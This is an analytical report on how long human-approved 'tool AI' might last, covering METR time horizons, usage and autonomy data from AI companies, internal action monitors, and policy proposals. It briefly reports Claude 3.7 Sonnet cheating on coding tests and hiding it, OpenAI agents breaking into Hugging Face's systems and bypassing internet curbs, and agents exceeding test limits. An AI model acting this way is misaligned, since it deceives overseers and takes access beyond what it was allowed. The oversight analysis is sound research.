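How much of the problem people solve before the AI starts may explain these results better than the difference between decisions and creative work. That difference cannot explain why AI did far better on GDPval reports than on research papers, since both are creative work. In the diagnosis trial, the researchers supplied the facts and the question, and the graders had an agreed way to score the answer. GDPval also supplied the facts but left more room for taste. The research agents had to decide which ideas were worth testing and when the evidence was good enough, and they did both badly.

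If this explanation is right, human approval is least likely to last in short decisions where the AI already has the facts and people can score the answer. It is more likely to last in long projects where part of the job is working out what a good result would be. But none of the studies of long projects tested people and AI working together, so we can only infer the value of a human partner there from AI's failures. The experiments also measured average performance with little at stake, so they are a poor guide to decisions like diagnosis, where one missed error can kill someone even if AI scores higher than a physician.

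## How much deployed AI now acts without step-by-step approval

Companies and their staff decide how much AI may do on its own, mostly without experiments to guide them. By late 2026, they had given AI the most freedom in software development, where experienced users often let agents work without approving each step. Most of the detailed evidence comes from AI companies' records of their own products and employees, so outsiders can check little of it.

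### The length of task AI can finish

The best-known measure of how much AI can do alone comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The measure, called a time horizon, is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR expects it to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

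METR uses self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can score. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, times them on most of the tasks, and averages their successful attempts. For the remaining tasks, it relies on estimates or on times from quality checks. It then gives the AI model a set of software tools and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, and METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is:

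chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

The table below combines estimates that Lee (2026) lists in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* with METR's figures for three Claude models. METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, so small differences between rows mean little.

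| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Measured by May 2026 | At least 16 hours |

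*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that its growth might have sped up since 2024. More recent estimates put the doubling time at about four months.

The last two rows are very uncertain. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks, because the best models can already do most of them. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the set contains few very long tasks and METR has more often had to guess how long a person would take to do them. The choice of statistical method also matters more for long time horizons. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, the estimated horizons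 of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less.

Equal multiples on this scale also represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If so, the later gains in the table represent more progress than the earlier ones, even where the multiples are similar.

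A 50% success rate is also far too low for most work that nobody will check. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. A curve through those two points reaches 95% success at about two minutes. That figure is only illustrative, because METR doesn't publish horizons at very high success rates, which would take many more tasks to measure. In the earlier example, a company could stop paying $50 for reviews that prevented $1,000 mistakes once the success rate reached 95%. If its work resembled METR's tasks, the company would still have reason to review almost everything Opus 4.5 did.

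### Test tasks and real work

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He notes that METR's tasks rarely penalise mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource, and never involve working with others. METR acknowledges these differences from real work and adds that its human testers lack the background knowledge of someone who does the job every day. It has also found that AI does substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it.

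OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in its own research without help in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These rates suggest a 50% time horizon of roughly two or three hours on this work, compared with at least 16 hours on METR's tests for a model from early in the year. These are OpenAI's own estimates, and the two sets of tasks differ in many ways, but such a large gap is hard to explain unless real work is harder for AI than test tasks of the same length.

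Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart exaggerates what AI can do at work by a large and growing margin. He is convincing about what AI can do now. But success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, and success on the longer tasks more than doubled, so data from real work also supports one claim made by Witkin's opponents, that AI is improving quickly.

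METR's November update includes some less tidy tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models on skills useful for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The agents whose research papers failed review had shown similarly poor judgment.

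### Ability is not permission

METR says explicitly that the time horizon measures how hard a task is. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a task that takes a person 16 hours might take an agent only a few. People often read the horizon as the length of time an AI can be left to run. Even Anthropic, which makes Claude, came close to this in *When AI builds itself* (2026) when it wrote that Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours.

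A time horizon also doesn't measure what people have allowed an AI to do. A product built on a very capable model may ask permission before every command, while a much weaker model may send thousands of emails that nobody reads first. When the Mythos result came out, *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued that a record on METR's chart would not by itself persuade American companies to hand over control.

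METR's results are therefore not direct evidence of whether tool AI in the approval sense is ending. They do show that AI can finish longer and longer bounded tasks, which makes agents of Drexler's kind more useful. Every METR task has an end, so even a horizon of a thousand hours would not show that an AI could pursue an open-ended aim.

### What people hand over

In February 2025, Anthropic classified a sample of people's conversations with Claude. It counted 43% of use as automation, in which Claude performs the task directly, and 57% as augmentation, in which Claude and the person work on it together, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports that a later edition of the study classified nearly eight in ten interactions as automation among businesses that had built Claude into their own software.

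These figures describe different customers, so they don't show that automation nearly doubled. Someone chatting with Claude can easily reply and ask for changes, while a company that connects Claude to its software often wants a finished result. Automation in this sense can also happen without Claude taking any action. If a person asks Claude to translate a letter and accepts the first version, that counts as automation, but Claude has only produced text. The task is bounded, and the person still decides whether to send the letter. An economy full of automation like this could still be using tool AI in every sense.

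Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls made through the API that companies use to build on Claude. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending a message. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

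The 73% measures human involvement rather than approval of each action, so someone who gave an instruction at the start and then left could count as involved. Claude made the classifications and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic regards the figure as an upper limit. The true figure could also be higher, because a customer's staff might review the finished work somewhere Anthropic cannot see.

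Whether AI is a tool in the approval sense depends on whether people approve its consequential actions, and Anthropic's figures suggest that in early 2026 most actions were not very consequential. People also seemed to be present for most actions. But the average approval rate over a million actions can be high even if the rate for the few thousand irreversible ones is much lower. The average also gives extra weight to jobs with many small steps, since a coding agent that edits a file 200 times is counted 200 times.

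People were less involved in harder work. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls for the simplest goals, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step may be impractical when a job has hundreds. People who attempt complex jobs may also have more experience with agents and trust them more.

Some of the recorded uses had no obvious end. One group of agents traded cryptocurrency for profit with little apparent supervision, and another monitored computer systems. A standing instruction to make money is much more open-ended than a request to fix a bug, so these cases are evidence that some deployed AI is not tool AI in the bounded-task sense. But they were a small part of the traffic, and Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. Nearly half of tool calls were for software engineering, and no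 other field accounted for more than a few percent.

### Approving less but interrupting more

Anthropic has more complete records for Claude Code, its coding agent, because it can follow a whole session. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn this off. People who had used it fewer than 50 times approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it 750 times.

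Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the work Claude does between receiving an instruction and stopping. A new user who approves every action has little need to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent start and steps in if it goes wrong. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or correct a mistake.

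Anthropic argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, which doesn't require approving every action. That is reasonable for code, since people can test it before release and undo most mistakes. But an interruption comes after the agent has begun to act, and it works only if someone is watching. It would be little help after an agent had transferred money or deleted a company's backups. Anthropic also sells the agent, so it has a commercial interest in the view that less approval can be safe.

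These users are like the programmer in the earlier example who lets an assistant edit a whole project. Their agents still do bounded tasks, but we can't tell from the rate of automatic approval whether anyone reviews the finished code before publishing it.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. Before that decline, they had lengthened smoothly, without jumps when Anthropic released better models. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users were learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work, and that existing models could handle more freedom than people gave them. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December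 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Independence did not jump with each new model, as it would have if ability had been the only limit. Trust seems to have been a limit too, and it grew more slowly than ability. This helps explain why people can keep requiring approval for a while after AI is good enough to work without it. They could also keep dropping that requirement even if AI stopped improving, as they got used to the agents they already had.

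Claude Code also involved users in decisions by asking them questions. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. About a third of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches, and only 11% were to get approval or confirmation before acting. These stops preserve some human control over the plan, but the agent decides when to make them.

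The records end in early 2026, and use has grown since. Anthropic later reported that the proportion of projects with signs of coding agents on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, had more than doubled since late 2025. By mid-2026, Claude Code alone produced about 4.5% of all public code changes on the site, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). Other fields may not adopt agents as quickly. In law or medicine, checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it, so users have fewer chances to learn when they can trust an agent.

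### AI that helps to build AI

Drexler predicted that AI would automate AI research through many bounded services while people set the goals. The closest available test of this prediction is AI companies' own research. These companies have the best models, know how to use them, and gain a great deal from faster research. If people were no longer useful in this work, these companies would probably be among the first to find out.

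Anthropic measures AI autonomy on a scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no person involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and Anthropic found none at AL5.

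Anthropic produced these figures from Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models did the rating. Close direction is also hard to distinguish from general supervision, so part of the increase could come from how staff describe their work. Still, the change is very large for six months, and it was mostly in how often people checked. An AI goes from collaborating to leading when a researcher stops approving each experiment and instead describes the question and reads the result.

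At AL5, the AI would notice a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use. It might stop once it had solved the problem, so it would not necessarily be an open-ended agent. But it would be choosing its own tasks, which is the change that matters most for tool AI in the bounded-task sense.

In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect, usually within seconds. It examined more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000. A second system looked for problems afterwards, and each week it flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work for more automated review and passed about 50 of the most serious to people.

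Anthropic has therefore automated the check before each action. This check is not an approval step, although it may catch dangerous commands that a tired reviewer would miss. Staff still see the results of the projects they supervise, but by August they rarely approved individual actions, and they could hardly have done more with a billion decisions a month.

People still played an important part in checking code. The Next Web reports that as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became the slowest part of the process, which Anthropic described as an example of Amdahl's law. This partly matches what Gwern's argument predicts. There was clearly pressure to remove human reviewers, but they were still in place in mid-2026.

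OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 35% of those that involved launching runs and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that the agents often needed close supervision, because work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took people a long time to correct. In September, OpenAI had said that people still set its research priorities, and that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully had needed a person to intervene.

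Researchers at OpenAI were nevertheless using agents on a scale that would make it hard for one person to examine each step. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October, and the top tenth each used at least $23,000 worth.

The only substantial outside check comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast over the previous year as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. METR found that people remained in control and that much of the benefit came from using AI as a research assistant, but it also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

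Few readers can judge how strong those signs are. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic said was to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR added that much of the hidden evidence was open to several plausible interpretations. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

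Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model gave a far higher estimate, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. This doesn't directly contradict METR's figure, which covers the whole company over a year when most people had weaker models. But the staff estimates came from informal polls and interviews, and people may not be good at judging how long a job would have taken without help.

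So far, these records fit Drexler's account fairly well. AI is speeding up AI research, although no machine is redesigning itself alone, and researchers spend more of their time choosing goals and judging results. The work consists mostly of tasks that people assign, which makes it tool AI in the bounded-task sense. His account fits less well if tool AI means that people approve what happens, because the agents take most of their steps without anyone checking them and the share of work they lead has grown quickly. With 30,000 agents running, only a careful study could also establish how many of their tasks came from a person rather than another agent.

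Records of use are least useful for judging whether AI has goals of its own. An agent may or may not be doing what its user asked, whether it works for three hours without approval or asks permission at every step. Incidents offer a little more evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. But one such incident is not enough to show that they had a goal beyond their assigned task.

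## Whether rules or agreements could keep AI tool-like

By late 2026, AI companies had good reasons to let agents do more without approval, and they were doing so. Under these conditions, tool AI can last only if something restrains developers. Three proposals from 2025 describe how that might work, and each draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable AI differently.

### An AI that only estimates probabilities

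In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose that developers build a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. They divide agency into intelligence, goals and "affordances", meaning the actions open to a system. They think an AI needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one should prevent most of the danger. Their design removes both goals and nearly all actions, in case one restriction fails.

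A Scientist AI has two components. A world model proposes theories to explain the available data and gives more weight to simple ones that fit the data well. An inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is true by averaging over the theories. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, but one implies that a drug is harmful and the other implies that it is harmless. The machine should put the chance of harm at 50%, whereas an ordinary neural network might settle on one theory and give a wrong answer with high confidence.

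Several features are meant to keep the AI from developing goals. It learns from a fixed set of data, so it cannot improve its training score by changing the world. It keeps no memory between questions. Each question has one correct probability, so the AI cannot choose an answer for its effect on the reader. A user can also ask for a forecast about an imagined world in which nobody sees the forecast, to avoid predictions that come true because people believe them. A theory containing a hidden agenda would be longer than one without it. Each extra bit of length halves a theory's initial weight, so ten extra bits would make it about 1,000 times less likely initially.

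These arguments apply best to a perfectly trained system, and a real one would only approximate the right probabilities. When Bengio and colleagues wrote their paper, researchers had tried the main training methods only on short theories about particular subjects, with networks much smaller than those of leading AI models. The paper also concedes that asking a Scientist AI for plans of action could bring back some of the dangers of goal-seeking.

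*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that developers cannot make AI a docile tool just by wanting one, because training produces behaviour nobody asked for. Its example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes cheated on programming problems and, according to users, hid the cheating. Bengio and colleagues object to current training for much the same reason, so they propose replacing it. Whether their replacement would work is still disputed, and arguments alone probably can't settle that.

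If a Scientist AI worked, it would be tool AI in the strictest sense, an advice-only system with no goals. But one use that Bengio and colleagues propose, as a guardrail for agents, could end the tool period in the approval sense. The system would estimate the chance that a proposed action breaks any plausible reading of the safety rules, and block the action if that chance was too high. A company with a trustworthy guardrail would have less reason to pay a human reviewer. Anthropic's automated monitor already does a cruder version of this job.

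### Limits on chips and liability for developers

Aguirre would allow many more kinds of AI. He defines AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, at or above the level of the most capable people. He counts a system as a tool if it lacks at least one of these. His tools include a self-driving car, which is narrow, and a brilliant general adviser that can hardly act on its own. A tool in his sense can therefore act without approval, as Drexler's services can.

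Aguirre would begin by capping computation, measured in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). No AI could use more than 10^27 FLOP in total, which was more than any developer had used to train a model as of early 2025. It also could not run faster than 10^20 FLOP per second, which he roughly equates to the output of 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip at the time.

The chips would help to enforce the caps. A chip could carry a licence for a set amount of computation and stop working once it had used that amount. It could also be built to connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. Inspectors could check a chip's location by timing its reply to a message. If a signed reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip must be less than 300 kilometres away, because light cannot travel farther and back in that time.

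Aguirre's other main measure is strict liability for developers of highly autonomous, general and capable AI. Someone harmed by such a system would not have to prove that the developer was careless. Developers could return to ordinary liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Strict liability would give companies a reason to keep reviews that mainly protect other people, such as the $500 review in the earlier example.

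Only the liability rule targets autonomy. The caps would stop a developer from building an enormous model, but a smaller one could still act without supervision. Aguirre calls computation a stand-in for capability, which is a stand-in for risk, and he admits the caps will become harder to maintain. He cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the computation needed for the most capable AI fell at the same rate, a system that needs 10^27 FLOP today would need about 10^25 in five years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the caps or find something else to measure.

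### Keeping control of what an agent can run

The narrowest of the three proposals comes from researchers at Hugging Face. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, sort AI systems into five levels according to how much the model decides:

- In a simple processor, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next.
- In a router, the model chooses between paths that a programmer has written.
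- In a tool-calling system, it chooses which function to run and with what inputs.
- In a multi-step agent, it also decides what to do next and when to stop.
- A fully autonomous agent writes new code and runs it.

They object only to the last level. At the first four, developers still decide which functions exist, so they can block an action such as contacting an outside party. An agent that can write and run any code may create a way around its limits that no developer foresaw. To illustrate the danger of removing people, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people found the mistake by comparing different warning systems.

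Mitchell and colleagues find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy. This is hard to reconcile with their analysis, in which AI becomes more helpful at each higher level of autonomy because it needs less guidance. They would presumably reply that multi-step agents already provide most of that help.

A bigger difficulty is that coding agents routinely write and run new code. The paper's fuller definition covers only code that goes "beyond predefined constraints", so a coding agent confined to an isolated copy of a project might be allowed. The rule's strictness would then depend on how tightly developers set those constraints. Even a strict version would protect human control only over an agent's limits, which is weaker than requiring humans to approve its actions.

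### Telling a tool from an agent

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate each level of autonomy with a line or two of code. Turning a system that calls one function into a multi-step agent takes little more than a loop that prompts the model for the next step until the model signals that it is done. Both systems use the same model, so an inspector who examined only the model could not tell them apart.

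A Scientist AI has the same weakness as Bostrom's oracle, because a user could keep asking it what an agent would do and have other software carry out the answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges this and concludes that technical measures cannot solve the problem without laws and treaties. Aguirre also concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable AI that people can't easily make autonomous. Drexler's "no bright line" between services and agents is therefore a problem for regulators even if no tool ever becomes an agent by accident.

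Rules could instead apply to things an inspector can observe, such as how many chips a developer is running or which accounts an AI can use. Human approval may be easiest to enforce where an action takes effect. For example, a bank could require a named person to confirm every large payment, without needing to know whether an AI agent had prepared it. Companies have sometimes set such limits voluntarily. In early 2025, Mitchell and colleagues noted that companies had held back agents that could make purchases on their own, because an agent connected to a bank account could empty it.

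The bank's rule would fail if people confirmed payments without reading them. It also would not cover what agents do on a developer's own computers, where only someone with inside access can check. In a 2026 trial review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had some access to OpenAI's internal systems and found several security weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. An inspector enforcing a treaty between hostile governments would need to check more thoroughly, probably with less cooperation.

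### How long rivals could hold back

An agreement that everyone can check may still fail if someone gains enough by breaking it. Suppose ten developers agree not to build open-ended agents, and each has an independent 5% chance of defecting in any year. The chance that all ten keep the agreement for a year is 0.95^10, or about 0.60. After about 16 months, it is more likely than not that at least one has defected.

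With n developers, a yearly chance p that each defects, and t years, the general formula is:

chance that nobody defects = (1 − p)^(n × t)

| Developers | Yearly chance that each defects | Chance restraint lasts one year | Chance it lasts five years | Time until failure is as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 60% | 8% | 16 months |
| 10 | 1% | 90% | 61% | About 7 years |
| 3 | 5% | 86% | 46% | About 4.5 years |
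| 3 | 1% | 97% | 86% | About 23 years |

Monitoring could move the developers from the first row to the second. If inspectors stopped four out of five attempts before the agent was finished, the chance of a successful defection would fall from 5% to 1%. Penalties deter developers from trying. A developer who cares only about money will comply if the penalty times the chance of being caught exceeds the gain from cheating. If cheating would earn $10 billion and inspectors catch one cheat in five, the penalty has to exceed $50 billion. If they catch four in five, it only has to exceed $12.5 billion. Few companies could pay the larger sum, so penalties probably can't make up for poor monitoring.

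Real developers do not decide independently. If the same events tempted all of them at once, the chance of a year without a defection would be above 60%, and could be as high as 95%. But developers who suspected a rival of defecting would be more likely to defect too. A single defection would matter most if the defector's agent gave it a lead that others felt they had to match.

Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about $10 quadrillion, and argue that only global coordination can end the race to build more autonomous systems. They hope coordination would be easier if non-agentic AI could supply many of the same benefits, since each country would then give up less by complying. Gwern's argument is a reason to doubt that non-agentic AI could supply the benefits that come from speed.

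Aguirre's argument relies on the concentrated supply of advanced chips. Only one company makes the machines needed to etch the most advanced chips, one manufacturer produces the vast majority of those chips, and a few firms design them. Governments could therefore monitor AI through a handful of companies. The closing chapter on the Keep the Future Human website says the limits would need international cooperation, "but less than one might think".

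Rules or agreements would still need the United States and China to take part. Aguirre wants each to decide for its own reasons not to build superintelligence, and then to sign an agreement that reassures both. He argues that AGI would take power away from the governments that built it. A government that believed this would hold back largely on its own and have little reason to cheat. He compares this with armies of cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, which countries have chosen not to create although they probably could. But he admits that attempts to stop major powers from developing a technology they strongly want have a poor record. His plan is much more likely to work if governments come to share his view of AGI than if they sign while still hoping to win the race.

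### Whether waiting makes the first agents more dangerous

Even successful restraint could have a downside. Many people once expected developers to build weak agents first and improve them gradually, leaving time to learn from agents too poor at planning to do much damage. If developers stop work on agents but keep improving tools that plan and forecast, the first open-ended agent might have excellent planners to consult from the start. This is called the "planning overhang" argument, after "hardware overhang", a stock of powerful computers that new software could suddenly put to use.

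The argument also casts doubt on some safety research. Suppose researchers raise a planning tool's reliability from slightly below human level to human level. People gain little, because they could already plan that well, but an agent that could not would gain a lot. Supporters of the argument believe someone will eventually build agents, so they conclude that developers should build them sooner and slow down work on planning tools.

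Part of this argument is out of date. By 2026, millions of people could use bounded-task agents, and developers were learning from the agents' failures. That learning could continue under a ban on open-ended agents, but not under a ban on all agents. The argument also assumes that restraint ends suddenly. If governments relaxed the rules in stages, people could test somewhat more autonomous systems at each stage before governments allowed the next.

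The proposals also differ in how much capability they would let build up for later agents. Aguirre's caps apply to tools as well as agents, so they would limit the planners' growth, but algorithms would keep improving. At the rate in the image-recognition study, three years of progress would make the same computation about 16 times as effective, and lifting the caps all at once would release that gain. Scientist AI would let more capability build up, because its designers want it to become extremely capable and expect that someone could turn it into an agent.

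Bengio and colleagues would use those capabilities for defence. A Scientist AI could screen the actions of agents and help researchers find out whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible. They think people may eventually need one to defend against a dangerous agent, because treaties cannot remove the risk entirely. Aguirre, who wants limits to last until people understand AI much better, also leaves open the possibility of going beyond them later.

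Delay has no value if people use it only to build better planners, as the overhang argument implies. But the argument is weaker as a reason to hurry, because building agents sooner would give up time that defenders could use, just to avoid a sudden jump that depends on how the restrictions end.

### What companies did in 2026

Two leading developers paused some of their work in 2026, after their agents acted outside the limits set for them in tests and training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. In the same month, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

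OpenAI's next pause, in September, came closer to keeping AI tool-like. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the pause covered training, evaluation and other use of the most capable models "with tool-use (defined broadly)". Tools here are programs, such as web browsers, that let a model act. As worded, the pause seems to have still allowed the models to answer questions, so OpenAI had in effect told its staff to treat its best agents as advice-only systems.

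OpenAI paused frontier model training for 11 days over security concerns, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It repaired the weaknesses it had found, then resumed training and internal use on 1 October. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI barred the models from the internet.

The pause is good evidence that a company can quickly take away its agents' ability to act, even when no law requires it, but weak evidence that companies would do so for years. OpenAI stopped to make its agents safe enough to restart, and it lost little ground to rivals in 11 days. Aguirre had expected public education or a serious disaster caused by AI to create the will to stop. The incidents of 2026 were alarming enough to prompt repairs, but they did not lead to a lasting limit on agents.

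Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry, and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with a controlled slowdown, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. A slowdown would delay both tools and agents, so it would lengthen the tool period without making it more stable. Evaluators with real access could do more, since they would make it harder to break an agreement secretly.

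On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary. Auditors might lower the chance that a company breaks it undetected, but a company that withdrew would face no legal penalty.

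### What the law covers

American policy on AI still consists mainly of voluntary pledges and executive orders, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. Members of Congress introduced several bills in 2026, but by late October they had not passed a comprehensive law and were away until after the November elections.

Some of the bills aim to ensure that people can stop an AI. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The Stop Rogue AI Act would set national standards for finding, monitoring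 and shutting down dangerous agents in government and company networks, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026). An open-ended agent could meet a shutdown requirement as long as someone could turn it off.

Anthropic's draft bill would restrict models based on how much harm they might do. Tom's Hardware reports that the government could block a release only if the model risked causing $1 billion in damage or killing or injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. An independent evaluator would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department. To block the release, the department would have to persuade a federal judge. An agent that ran a company without supervision could pass this test, while an advice-only system that could help design a biological weapon might fail it.

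Policy researcher Charlie Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House, according to Yeni Şafak. The draft would also override some state laws, although Anthropic had said in June states should keep their full authority unless there was a strong federal law.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed something closer to Aguirre's plan. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says their bill would permanently ban superintelligence, temporarily halt work on some advanced models, and create a federal department to approve others. People who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill takes some account of autonomy, because its definition of superintelligence includes systems able to plan and carry out actions that would end human control. But it would not restrict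 ordinary agents unless they had dangerous capabilities, and it was still in committee in the autumn.

The European Union's AI Act goes further in requiring human involvement, though only for some uses. As passed in 2024, it requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and step in. An agent could meet that requirement without anyone approving its actions. The Act does require approval for one use, which is identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Aguirre criticises the Act for exempting military AI and for not treating AGI as an unacceptable risk.

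## Estimates of how long a tool period might last

Few people have tried to estimate how long tool AI will last. Most available dates come from forecasts of when AI will be able to do some kind of work, but people may keep control of that work long after AI could do it alone. The estimates also use different start and end points, so two estimates of ten years may describe very different periods.

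### Ten years, and what follows them

The most direct estimate comes from Grace's reading group on *Superintelligence*. One member asked whether anything would work better than a treaty against moving from tools to agents. Another replied that people might use tool AI for only "on the order of 10 years or so", and concluded that long-term instability was not a danger.

The second member gave no reason for the figure and did not say when the ten years would start. In the same comment, the member discussed how expensive the first human-level AI might be, so the period probably starts when such systems first exist. If it had started with the reading group in 2014, it would have ended in 2024, when coding agents were only beginning to spread.

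A shorter tool period needs less stability. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that someone abandons tool AI and everyone else feels forced to follow. Tool AI would then have about a 60% chance of lasting ten years and an 8% chance of lasting fifty.

The commenter's conclusion leaves out what happens after the ten years. Suppose that moving to open-ended agents without preparation has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, and that ten years of preparation would cut this to 2%. If an early end means no useful preparation at all, then:

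overall risk = chance of ending early × 20% + chance of lasting ten years × 2%

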